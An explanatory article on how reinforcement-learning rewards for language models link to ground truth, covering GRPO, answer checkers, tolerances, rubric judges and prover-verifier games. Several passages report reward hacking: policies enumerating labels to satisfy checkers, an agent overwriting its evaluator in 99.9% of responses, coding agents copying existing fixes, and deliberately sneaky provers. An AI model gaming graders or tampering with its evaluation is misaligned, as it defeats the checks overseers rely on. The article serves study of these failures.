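# How Verifiable a Reward Must Be: Linking Grading Criteria to Ground Truth and Designing for the Uncertainty That Remains

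## What a reward function checks, and where its link to the truth can break

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to write from a large amount of text. The model, called the policy during this training, answers prompts. A grader gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the policy. The grader can be a fixed program that matches answers or runs tests (a checker), a second language model (a judge), or a person.

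A reward is useful only to the extent that it rises when answers improve. This is easy to arrange for some tasks, such as multiplying 17 by 24, where a program can compare the answer with 408. No program can check an answer about how to break bad news to a patient in this way, so the score will rest on somebody's opinion. Most tasks lie somewhere between these two, and even the easy ones tend to be harder to grade than multiplication.

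### The training loop

In one round of training on a prompt, the policy writes several responses, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The grader scores them. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then makes the responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run of 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. That is more than five million graded responses, so the grader in such a run has to be a machine.

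The algorithm in that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in 2024. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response is likely to score. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Write μ for the mean of the group's rewards and σ for their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. A response with reward r then has the advantage

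$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Take eight responses to one problem, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let three of them pass. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each passing response therefore gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. (These figures divide the squared deviations by the size of the group, the convention that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, writes out. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.21 and −0.72.)

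The algorithm applies a response's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, so a muddled step in a passing response becomes more likely along with the rest. The objective also restrains the change in two ways that have nothing to do with whether the response was right. It limits how much one update can gain from shifting a response's probability, and it penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model.

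Nothing in the formula refers to the truth. The three responses with +1.29 are the ones the grader passed, and the arithmetic would be the same if it had passed three others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, makes the same point from theory. An idealized analysis finds that GRPO raises the policy's success rate, but the analysis holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so "success" means whatever the grader accepts.

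### Where verifiable rewards came from

The established grader for this kind of training was a learned preference model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the policy trains against that prediction. The method suits qualities that nobody can write a rule for, such as helpfulness, and DeepSeek still used a version of it for general prompts. Its helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. The score from such a reward model is an estimate of a preference, in this case a language model's preference.

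*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly published training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, named the alternative "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It kept the objective of training from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the response is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. Its 29,946 prompts came with simple ways to check the answer. For grade-school word problems, a program compared the last number in the response with the answer key. For instructions with a checkable constraint, Lambert and colleagues wrote one function per type of constraint. Earlier work, which they credit, had already rewarded models for matching answers in mathematics. They trained with PPO rather than GRPO, so the kind of reward does not determine the choice of algorithm.

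Lambert and colleagues' results are what one would expect if training mainly improves what the reward checks. The smaller Tülu model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, while its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Some runs scored as high as 89.4 on GSM8K, but those models tended to do worse on other benchmarks. When a learned reward model's scores were added to the verifiable reward, the results became noisier and the GSM8K score was lower.

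DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous a few months later. For its first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave one reward for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and another, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek says it kept learned reward models away from reasoning tasks because, in its experience, they are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy finds responses that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model as the policy changes would also take a great deal of computing and complicate the process. When DeepSeek later trained the full R1 model, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer exposure risked hacking.

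Preferring rules to learned scores is sensible where rules are available, but some descriptions make stronger claims for rules. DeepSeek-AI (2024), in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, calls rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write that "the model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". These claims are partly right, since flattery does not make a program compile. But a compiler is only one part of a reward function, and a policy that cannot fool the compiler may still earn the reward for the wrong thing.

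### Intended reward, false positives and false negatives

To call a grader wrong, one needs something for it to be wrong about. That is the intended reward: the score a response would get if one could measure the quality the designer wants without error. A false positive is a bad response that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a good response that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that get through, and the false-negative rate is the share of good ones that do not. (Subtracting both from one gives Youden's index, J, a single-number summary of how informative the verdicts are.)

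The designer has to decide what the reward is meant to measure, and that decision determines which grades count as errors. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Accepting it is right if the designer wants correct answers, but it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. In the second case, a checker that reads only the last line will produce many false positives even if its code has no bugs.

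Suppose three responses in the group of eight are good, but the grader also accepts one of the five bad ones. Four now pass, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the bad response goes from −0.77 to +1.00, while the three good ones drop from +1.29 to +1.00. The policy learns to do something bad. Suppose instead that the grader rejects one of the three good responses. The other two get +1.73, and the rejected one gets −0.58. The policy still learns from good examples, but it also learns to avoid a correct approach.

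A false positive affects training most on hard prompts, which the policy cannot yet solve. If all eight responses are bad and the grader rejects them all, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the grader wrongly accepts one, no good responses are rewarded alongside it, and it gets +2.65, about twice what a good response got in the original group. The value is this large because of the division by the standard deviation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this division gives more weight to questions on which nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail.

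### The chain from the quality wanted to the number used

Suppose a developer wants a model that helps people judge whether a company can pay its bills. One training prompt includes a balance sheet with current assets of 840 million and current liabilities of 560 million, and asks for the current ratio, which is the first divided by the second. The answer key lists 1.5. A checker takes the last number in the response, compares it with the key and returns 1 or 0. Few rewards are more verifiable than this one, but it can still fail in five places.

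The criterion may not capture what the developer wants. A response that gives 1.5 and concludes that the company is safe gets full marks, even if most of the company's current assets are inventory that nobody will buy. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the task was to work out a general logical rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels were correct. Models trained with verifiable rewards began listing the labels one by one, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Formal proof has the same weakness. The core program of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, certifies that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but a human reader must judge whether that statement captures the intended problem.

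The reference that the checker compares a response with can also be wrong. If the answer key gives last year's ratio by mistake, every correct response fails, and a response based on the wrong column passes. Widely used datasets contain such errors. Gupta and Joshi give error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on steps in mathematical solutions. A reference can also be incomplete without being wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) treat unit tests as their error-free standard for code, but note that passing a finite set of tests does not show that a program is correct on every input.

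A checker can also misread the answer. If it takes the last number in a response as the answer, it will read "The current ratio is 1.5, up from 1.3 in 2023" as 2023 and mark a good response wrong. Developers try to prevent this by requiring the answer in a fixed place, such as a box, but then the reward partly measures whether the policy has learned to use the box. Changing only how a program extracts answers can move scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Many of the training gains that papers report on MATH are smaller than that.

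Even with a correct key and a correctly extracted answer, the comparison may go wrong. A program that compares strings of characters will reject "3:2" when the key is 1.5, although the two are equal. Plesner and colleagues give a less obvious example of equal expressions, 1/e² − 1/6 and (6 − e²)/(6e²). Programs that do algebra before comparing catch more of these cases, but how many depends heavily on their settings. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewrites of the reference answer that were certain to be equivalent, and the share they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. A judge handles unfamiliar wording better than a program does but makes errors of its own, and some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

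The link can break in one last way even if every one of these steps is done correctly. A policy that works as an agent, with access to files and commands, may be able to change the answer key, the tests or the program that reports the score. A developer who leaves the key within the policy's reach is relying on the policy not to find it. In one coding experiment in the survey, where the policy could overwrite its evaluator, the share of responses that cheated reached 99.9% while the model solved 1.2% of the problems. But in another experiment of this type, only two of eight models learned to tamper when they had not first seen examples of it.

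### Grader error and specification error

These breaks call for different repairs, and the most important distinction is between grader error and specification error. A grader error is a wrong verdict on the criterion as written. For example, the criterion is "the stated ratio matches the accounts", the ratio does match, and the checker returns 0. A specification error is a criterion that does not capture what is wanted, even when the grader applies it perfectly. Misreadings, bad comparisons and tampering cause grader errors. A wrong key does too if the criterion refers to the accounts, but if the criterion is "matches the key", the checker's verdict is correct and the specification is at fault. It is better to write criteria about the fact than about the file meant to record it, because otherwise a faulty file counts as correct by definition.

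A false positive can come from either side, and the training reward looks the same in both cases. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, where a judge scored each response against a written list of criteria. The judge was weak in some runs and much stronger in others. A panel of three leading models not used in training then examined the results.

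To measure grader error, one study kept the prompts, responses and criteria fixed and changed only the judge. Under the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% over training, while under the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

To find specification error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared strong judges who had the list of criteria with strong judges who did not. Even after training with the better grader, the judges with the list preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the model from before training. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges without the list did so on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the lists rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant, which the lists mostly left out. The judges without a list are also language models with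 their own preferences, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not treat their panel as ground truth. But the loss of factual accuracy is hard to attribute to the judges' preferences, and applying the same list more accurately would not have fixed it.

Fixing a specification error requires changing what the reward measures. The reward for R1-Zero covered correct answers and tags but not readability. The model's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, although the checkers worked correctly. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language and accepted a slight loss in performance. The new criterion is exact and easy to compute, but it is still only a proxy for readability, because reasoning written entirely in English can be impossible to follow.

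## Placing a criterion on the scale from exact check to judgment

Researchers usually sort tasks into two groups. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) calls a task verifiable if correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) adds a group in between for tasks whose correct answer is hard to verify, for example because it is a matrix that can be written in many ways.

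Sorting whole tasks into bins is too coarse for designing a reward, because one prompt can call for several kinds of grading. Suppose a company has current assets of 482 million and current liabilities of 322 million, and the policy has to state the current ratio, name what drove its change since last year, and say whether the company's liquidity (its ability to pay bills as they fall due) is adequate. A grader can check the ratio and part of the answer about the change against the accounts, but whether the liquidity is adequate is a matter of opinion. It makes more sense to place each criterion on a scale, according to how much of the verdict is fixed by something outside the grader and how much the grader has to supply.

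### From a number to a vote

At the exact end of the scale, the grader compares a number with a reference. The accounts give 482/322 = 1.4969, and a program only has to find the number in the response and subtract. Somebody still has to choose a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.005, the program accepts 1.497 and 1.5 but rejects 1.49, which is the ratio truncated to two decimal places instead of rounded.

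If the answer is an expression, the rules of algebra determine whether it equals the reference, but the grader has to parse it first. A program that reduces fractions will accept 241/161 for 482/322. Sets, matrices and piecewise functions require more interpretation, and Aggarwal and colleagues found a popular rule-based checker fragile on such answers.

For code, the reference is a set of tests. A designer could ask for a function that computes the current ratio from any balance sheet, then run it on companies whose ratios she already knows. The computer checks whether the outputs match, but she decides which cases to test. A function that crashes when a company has no current liabilities will pass if the tests don't include such a company.

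A formal proof covers every case, so a proof checker is stricter than any test suite. Proof checking comes after tests on this scale only because a person still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the problem.

Further down the scale, a language model compares the response with the reference answer. Suppose the company's current assets were 430 million last year and its liabilities were the same, so the ratio rose from 1.335 to 1.497, and inventories account for 45 of the 52 million increase. The reference answer is "a build-up of inventories". If a response blames "unsold stock", the model has to decide whether that means the same thing. A program could do part of the check by confirming that inventories rose by 45 million, but it couldn't confirm why. Sales may have slowed, or the company may have stocked up for a busy season, and the only reference for the cause is management's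 explanation, if there is one.

With a rubric, the designer writes the criteria in advance but supplies no model answer. How much is left to the judge varies by criterion. "Names the line item that changed most" leaves very little to judgment, while "explains the change clearly" leaves nearly everything.

In an overall judgment, the judge decides what standard to apply as well as whether it is met. A liquidity ratio of 1.497 may be comfortable for a supermarket that sells its stock within weeks but low for a shipbuilder. Later events provide a partial check. If the company misses a payment next spring, its liquidity was probably inadequate, but if it pays everything on time, it may just have been lucky. Training also usually can't be delayed a year to find out.

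Another kind of reward looks exact but has no outside reference. The policy answers the same question many times, and a program rewards the most common answer. This comparison is as mechanical as checking a ratio, but if most samples divide liabilities by assets, the program will reward 0.668 whether or not that is correct. Mittal and colleagues tested a closely related method, in which the reward was the probability that the original model gave to a response. One small model scored 63.5% on a set of 500 math problems when they stopped training early and 19.6% when they let it run. They trace the collapse to short responses, which tend to have higher probability than long ones. The same model ended at 66.9% when it trained on correct answers instead.

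### The definition behind an exact answer

Even the tight question is only as exact as its definition. Suppose 40 million of the company's current assets is cash that a contract prevents it from spending freely. Excluding that cash lowers the ratio to 442/322 = 1.373. That change is about 25 times the tolerance of 0.005, so the choice of definition affects the answer far more than rounding does.

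Accounting rules settle some of this. Under the standards discussed in the IFRS Foundation's *Demand deposits with restrictions on use* (2026), a company must count cash as a current asset unless a restriction prevents its use for at least twelve months. If the restriction on the 40 million ends in ten months, 1.497 follows the standard. If it ends in fourteen, the company should have excluded the cash, and the correct ratio is 1.373. Investors may still want a stricter figure. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Amendments to IAS 7*, they worry about cash that a company cannot use to settle debt, for instance because moving it abroad would trigger a tax.

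Lenders write their own definitions. Law Insider's *Current Ratio*, a collection of contract clauses, includes one that adds the unused part of the borrower's credit line to current assets. If the unused part is 60 million, the company's ratio becomes 542/322 = 1.683 before the clause's other adjustments. Borrowers and lenders also negotiate over which cash to subtract from debt when they calculate leverage, and Sidley's *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026) mentions cash held outside the United States as a particular sticking point.

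A checker whose answer key is 1.497 will fail a response of 1.373, even if the response explains that its figure excludes the restricted cash. The designer can prevent this by putting the definition in the question, or by accepting either figure when the response states the matching definition.

### Four questions to ask of a criterion

People who call a criterion verifiable may mean that graders agree on it, that a reference exists before the response is written, that wrong answers seldom pass, or that passing is itself what the designer wants. A criterion can have any one of these properties without the others, so a designer should check for each one separately.

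The easiest question to test is whether two graders would reach the same verdict, since one can give both the same responses and keep them from conferring. For programs the result means little, because two copies of a checker with the wrong answer key agree every time. Disagreement between people is more useful, because it often means that the criterion needs a definition, as with the restricted cash.

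A criterion's place on the scale depends partly on whether there is something to compare the response with that existed before it. A balance sheet meets this condition, and nothing in the response can change it, whereas a majority answer is produced by the policy itself. A judge with no reference is less reliable than it may seem, because a fluent response can suggest the standard the judge then applies to it.

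A bad response can pass a check that looks only at the final output. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) examined coding agents that it was training to fix real software bugs, with tests that checked only the final code. In about 4% of runs the agent retrieved an existing solution, and 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% of all runs. The test results do not distinguish these passes from those in which the agent fixed the bug itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes the general point that a verifier cannot distinguish an answer that a model derived from one that it took from a stolen key.

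A solution can pass a check without doing what the designer wants. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project on models that operate computer interfaces, builds its training tasks automatically and requires each task's checker to return 0 in the starting state and 1 in a finished state that the builder knows how to reach. Meeting both conditions shows that the checker agrees with its own reference, so a separate stage examines whether it also matches the instruction. The Qwen Team required its tests to fail before a bug fix and pass after it, but still found tests that were unrelated to the instruction or expected a typing error in the output. It built a judge to screen for such tasks. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the judge scored 91 to 95 out of 100 at recognizing clear instructions, but only 75 to 81 at recognizing tests that matched them.

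The answers for the three questions about the company look like this:

| | State the current ratio | Name what drove its change | Is its liquidity adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would two graders agree? | Yes, once the prompt defines the ratio | Mostly on what moved, less on why | Often not |
| Does a reference exist beforehand? | The balance sheet | Two balance sheets for the amounts, at best management's account for the cause | No, though later events may help |
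| How could a bad response pass? | By reaching the number through faulty reasoning | By naming the right item and inventing a cause | By sounding like an analyst |
| Is passing what the designer wants? | Only as a step | In part | Yes, if the judge is right |

In this case the answers that are easier to grade are also less useful, but this isn't always so. A tax calculation, for example, can be checked exactly and can be all the customer wants.

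### Verifier's law and its critics

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes a strong claim about what verifiability does for training. His "verifier's law" holds that how easily one can train AI for a task is "proportional" to the task's verifiability, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

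- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- one can check many solutions at the same time;
- the verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible;
- one can easily rank many solutions to the same problem, and not only pass or fail them.

One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones, meets all five conditions. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by elaborate guess-and-check, has made progress on problems like it.

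Wei's broader evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also remarks that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have trouble becoming popular, which weakens the evidence because it leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. He also doesn't measure anything that would justify the word "proportional". The law is more convincing as a rule of thumb that training goes faster when feedback is quick, plentiful and accurate. His conditions also combine relevance and resistance to wrong answers into one requirement, that the verdict be closely linked to quality. A verdict closely linked to quality for ordinary responses can become less so once a policy trains on it.

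Wei does not claim that checking is always easier than producing. A Sudoku is hard to solve and easy to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* explains why people tend to overlook cases where checking is hard. Many base their intuition on the problems computer scientists call NP, which are often much harder to solve than to check. But NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check. The post's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running. Anyone can do this, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

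Some of the replies object that this has little to do with how people delegate work. A customer who cannot tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for a simpler one. The counterargument is that this fails against an adversary, who will look for a program that only seems simple to the customer. The defenders answer that finding a security hole is hard but confirming one someone else has found is easy. Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* has a similar example, in which language models point out possible bugs to human reviewers. That helps, but confirming one bug does not rule out others, and a reward for correct code depends on there being no others.

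Reinforcement learning resembles the adversarial case even if the policy has no intentions. Training makes whatever passes more likely, so a grader flaw that one response in a thousand hits by chance can become common. However, the designer can reject every response that the grader cannot check, an option that an ordinary inspector may lack. This rejects some good responses, but the policy can learn to write responses that the grader can check.

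Questions with many correct answers cause a different problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that a model needs to produce only one of those answers, while the grader must be able to tell correct from nearly correct for whatever answer the model gives. A program can recognize any odd number even though there are infinitely many, so the number of correct answers is not the obstacle in itself.

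The experimental evidence supports Wei somewhat more. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult math problems and then assessed each step of their own solutions, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same figure for both, so the models were catching some of their own mistakes. But their training had not rewarded them for writing mistakes that they would miss. The Qwen Team, which does train models against its graders, believes that reliably checking a coding agent's solution is now harder than producing one.

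### When to tighten

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, advises making a task verifiable wherever possible. A program returns the same score every time and uses almost no compute, the policy has no learned reward model to exploit, and when training goes wrong the designer can work out what the reward was encouraging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that a fixed checker removes reward-model error and that the "only failure mode" is a solution that passes without being correct. That failure mode covers most of what designers worry about, and the claim leaves out correct solutions that the checker rejects.

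Tightening a criterion can change the task. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the convenience of automatic scoring has pushed the field toward numerical and multiple-choice answers. When they removed the options from multiple-choice questions whose answers were mathematical objects, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some drop is natural because the model can no longer guess, but in one example they examined closely, the model had been working backwards from the options. A reward for choosing the right option would have encouraged this.

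In one experiment, four small models were trained to derive full expressions, with a strong language model as the grader. The models improved on questions of that type and on competition problems with numerical answers. The best results came from a run that left out multiple-choice data. This is good evidence that a looser check on the right task can work better than a stricter check on an easier one, at least when the grader is strong and has a reference answer.

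Tightening a criterion is worthwhile if the tight version is part of what the developer wants, but letting it replace the rest is risky. If the reward covers only the current ratio, the policy will learn only to divide current assets by current liabilities. A developer who wants sound views on liquidity still has to grade those views somehow, and can use the ratio as one component of the reward.

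### Moving a task up the scale

Often a designer can make the original question easier to check without replacing it. The simplest way is to do the difficult work before training. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good test cases do the same for code. Such preparation is not always enough. For example, a list of famous Dutch soccer players helps to grade the request "name a Dutch soccer player", but it will not include every valid answer. It can take less work to build the problem from its solution. A designer can easily multiply two large primes, which gives a factoring problem that is hard to solve but whose answer is already known.

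Another way is to split the question. "Is its liquidity adequate?" contains several questions with reference answers, such as how much debt falls due within 90 days, how much cash is free to use, and how much the company can still borrow. A program can check those answers. The judge then has to assess only how the response weighs them, which is a smaller task but still a matter of opinion.

A designer can also change the form of the answer so that a program can grade it exactly. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) takes a better and a worse response to an open-ended prompt, shuffles them, and trains the policy to pick the better one. The paper reports substantial gains on open-ended tasks. But the grading still depends on someone's earlier judgment of which response was better, and a policy that guesses between the two will pass half the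 time.

The reward can also require the policy to make its answers easy to check. For the current ratio, this could mean listing every line item that goes into each total. In some branches of mathematics, a solution can come with evidence that it is correct. *Variation in Verification* (2025) gives the example of dual certificates in convex optimization, which let anyone confirm efficiently that a proposed solution is the best possible. *Rethinking verifiability* suggests having a model write tests from a plain-language request and then searching for code that passes them. If the model misreads the request, the tests may repeat the mistake.

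In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train models to write checkable solutions, because rewarding only correct answers had a side effect. As a model got better at grade-school math, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to assess each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from before the training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

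The remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the compute. The verifier was meant to accept the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject incorrect ones from any similar model (soundness). In each round, the verifier first learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, and then the prover trained in two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The next round's verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions, so the same tricks no longer fooled it.

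Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution. By the end, contractors could assess the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had assessed the original model's. But the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

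In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided most of this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems, freezing it, and training a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original prover-verifier game. They used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

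Both versions of the game need problems with known answers to train the verifier, so neither can provide a reference for whether a company's liquidity is adequate. At most, a model might learn to lay out its work clearly on problems with an answer key and keep doing so on problems without one, but neither paper tested this.

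## Building exact checks: answer matching, program tests and formal proofs

An answer checker, such as one that compares a current ratio with the accounts, has to find the final answer in the response, put it in a standard form, and test whether it equals the reference.

### From response to verdict

A checker first looks for the answer in an agreed place, such as inside a box or after a set phrase like "The answer is". Some checkers do more of this extraction than others. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gave correct answers to several widely used mathematics checkers. When the answers were in boxes, one checker accepted 75.1% of them, another 8.0% and a third none. The third only compares strings and relies on other code to remove the box, so it isn't faulty. But a developer who switches to it without changing the extraction code will reject every correct boxed answer.

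The next step removes differences that don't affect meaning, such as spaces, a final full stop, or different ways of typesetting the same fraction. Xin found that two configurations of Hugging Face's Math-Verify checker rejected a correct fraction because a full stop followed it. Removing too much can also change the answer. A program that deletes every comma correctly reads 1,497 as a whole number, but also turns the pair (1, 5) into 15.

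One checker in Xin's audit compares answers in up to three steps, starting with the one that takes the least compute. It looks for identical strings, then for numbers within a tolerance, and finally uses an algebra program to test whether the two expressions are equal. It never rejected a correct answer that it judged, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of correct answers because it could not parse them. The developer has to decide what reward an unparsed response earns. A reward of 0 penalizes correct answers, while leaving these responses out of the group lets wrong answers avoid a penalty.

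### Choosing a tolerance

The unrounded ratio in the running example is 482/322 = 1.49689. Whether 1.50 or 1.5 should pass depends on what the developer wants. The table applies three rules to some possible responses, including one based on misreading current assets as 481 million.

| Response | Within 0.01% of the reference | Within 0.005 of the reference | Equal once the reference has as many decimals as the response |
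|---|---|---|---|
| 1.497 | accept | accept | accept |
| 1.50 or 1.5 | reject | accept | accept |
| 1.494 (assets misread) | reject | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject | accept |

The 0.01% rule rejects 1.50, which many analysts would consider correct. A margin of 0.005 accepts it but also accepts the misread balance sheet. Rounding the reference gets both cases right but also accepts 1, so it needs a minimum number of decimals. All three rules treat 1.50 and 1.5 alike, so a developer who wants exactly two decimals has to count the digits before converting the string to a number. The prompt should state this requirement so that the policy does not lose reward for breaking an unstated convention.

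Relative tolerances cause a worse problem with large whole numbers, because the margin grows with the answer. Xin tested the checkers with answers that were off by one. The checker with the algebra step allows a relative error of 0.01%. It rejected all of these wrong answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, since 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly 0.01%. Its overall error rate on the test, 16%, does not show this split.

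It is easy to be off by one in a counting problem, so a checker should compare counts exactly and allow tolerances only for measurements. Even then, a fixed tolerance can be too loose when the correct answer is small. With a tolerance of 0.005, a response of 0 passes when the correct answer is a default probability of 0.4% (0.004).

### What answer checkers get wrong

Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, but how often depends on which answers researchers test them on. In Xin's audit, mentioned earlier, four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites of the reference answers. String comparison did best, partly because Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, which for string comparison exclude unreduced fractions. The two Math-Verify configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites.

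Xin argues that the problem is string cleanup, not mathematics, because spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration. But that share depends heavily on the mix of rewrites, about half of which involved spaces or punctuation. The configuration rejected 37.2% of those, almost the same as the rate for rewritten sets (37.5%). Fixing the full stops first is still good advice because it is easy.

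Rewrites reveal a checker's weak spots, but a policy may rarely write answers in those forms. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, graded real responses instead. They used GPT-4o as the standard, after confirming that it agreed closely with human annotators. On four mathematics datasets, at least 99% of the responses that three rule-based checkers accepted were correct (their precision). The checkers accepted an average of 86% to 93% of the correct responses (their recall), depending on the checker. On general science questions, which included physics and finance, precision was at least 98%, but recall was only 35% to 58%. In one example, a checker rejected 45° because the answer key was π/4.

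Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers the rules misjudge more often. If so, the same checker will reject more correct answers as training improves the model.

A checker with high precision on easy problems can be much less precise on hard ones, where fewer responses are good. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are good, and a checker accepts 744 of them along with 8 of the 200 bad ones. Its precision is 98.9%. If it errs at the same rates on a harder set where only 50 of 1,000 responses are good, it will accept about 47 good responses and 38 bad ones, and its precision will fall to about 55%.

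Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only rejections. They sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and kept the 226,000 that had an answer in the required box but failed the check. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and when Xu and colleagues inspected 200 of those cases by hand, they found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of all correct answers. There were about a million responses in all, and if nearly all the others passed, the checker rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones, in line with Huang and colleagues' results.

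The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, as when the key was "any odd number of participants" and the policy's answer was "odd". Whether some of the other cases are errors depends on how the task is read. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% as correct when the key is 1.27%, but a developer who had asked for two decimals would not.

A checker also has to suit the type of answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify on 2,000 responses, half of them correct. Its verdicts were right for 83.6% of numbers and 72.0% of expressions, but for only 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of free text. Rejecting every response would have scored 50%, so the lowest scores probably treat answers that Math-Verify could not process as errors. For multiple choice, a one-line comparison of letters would work better.

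### A second look at the rejections

Since most of the errors are correct answers being rejected, a developer can trust the acceptances and have a small language model recheck the rejections. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that takes the question, the answer key and the rejected answer, and returns only "True" or "False". Compared with training on the rules alone, adding this second check raised average accuracy by 2.6 points for one policy and 2.8 points for another. It required 6% more computation.

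Part of the explanation is that the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response is marked wrong. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct response to about 50% of prompts. When stronger language models graded the same responses, that share fell to 35%. The second stage can make some of these groups useful for training.

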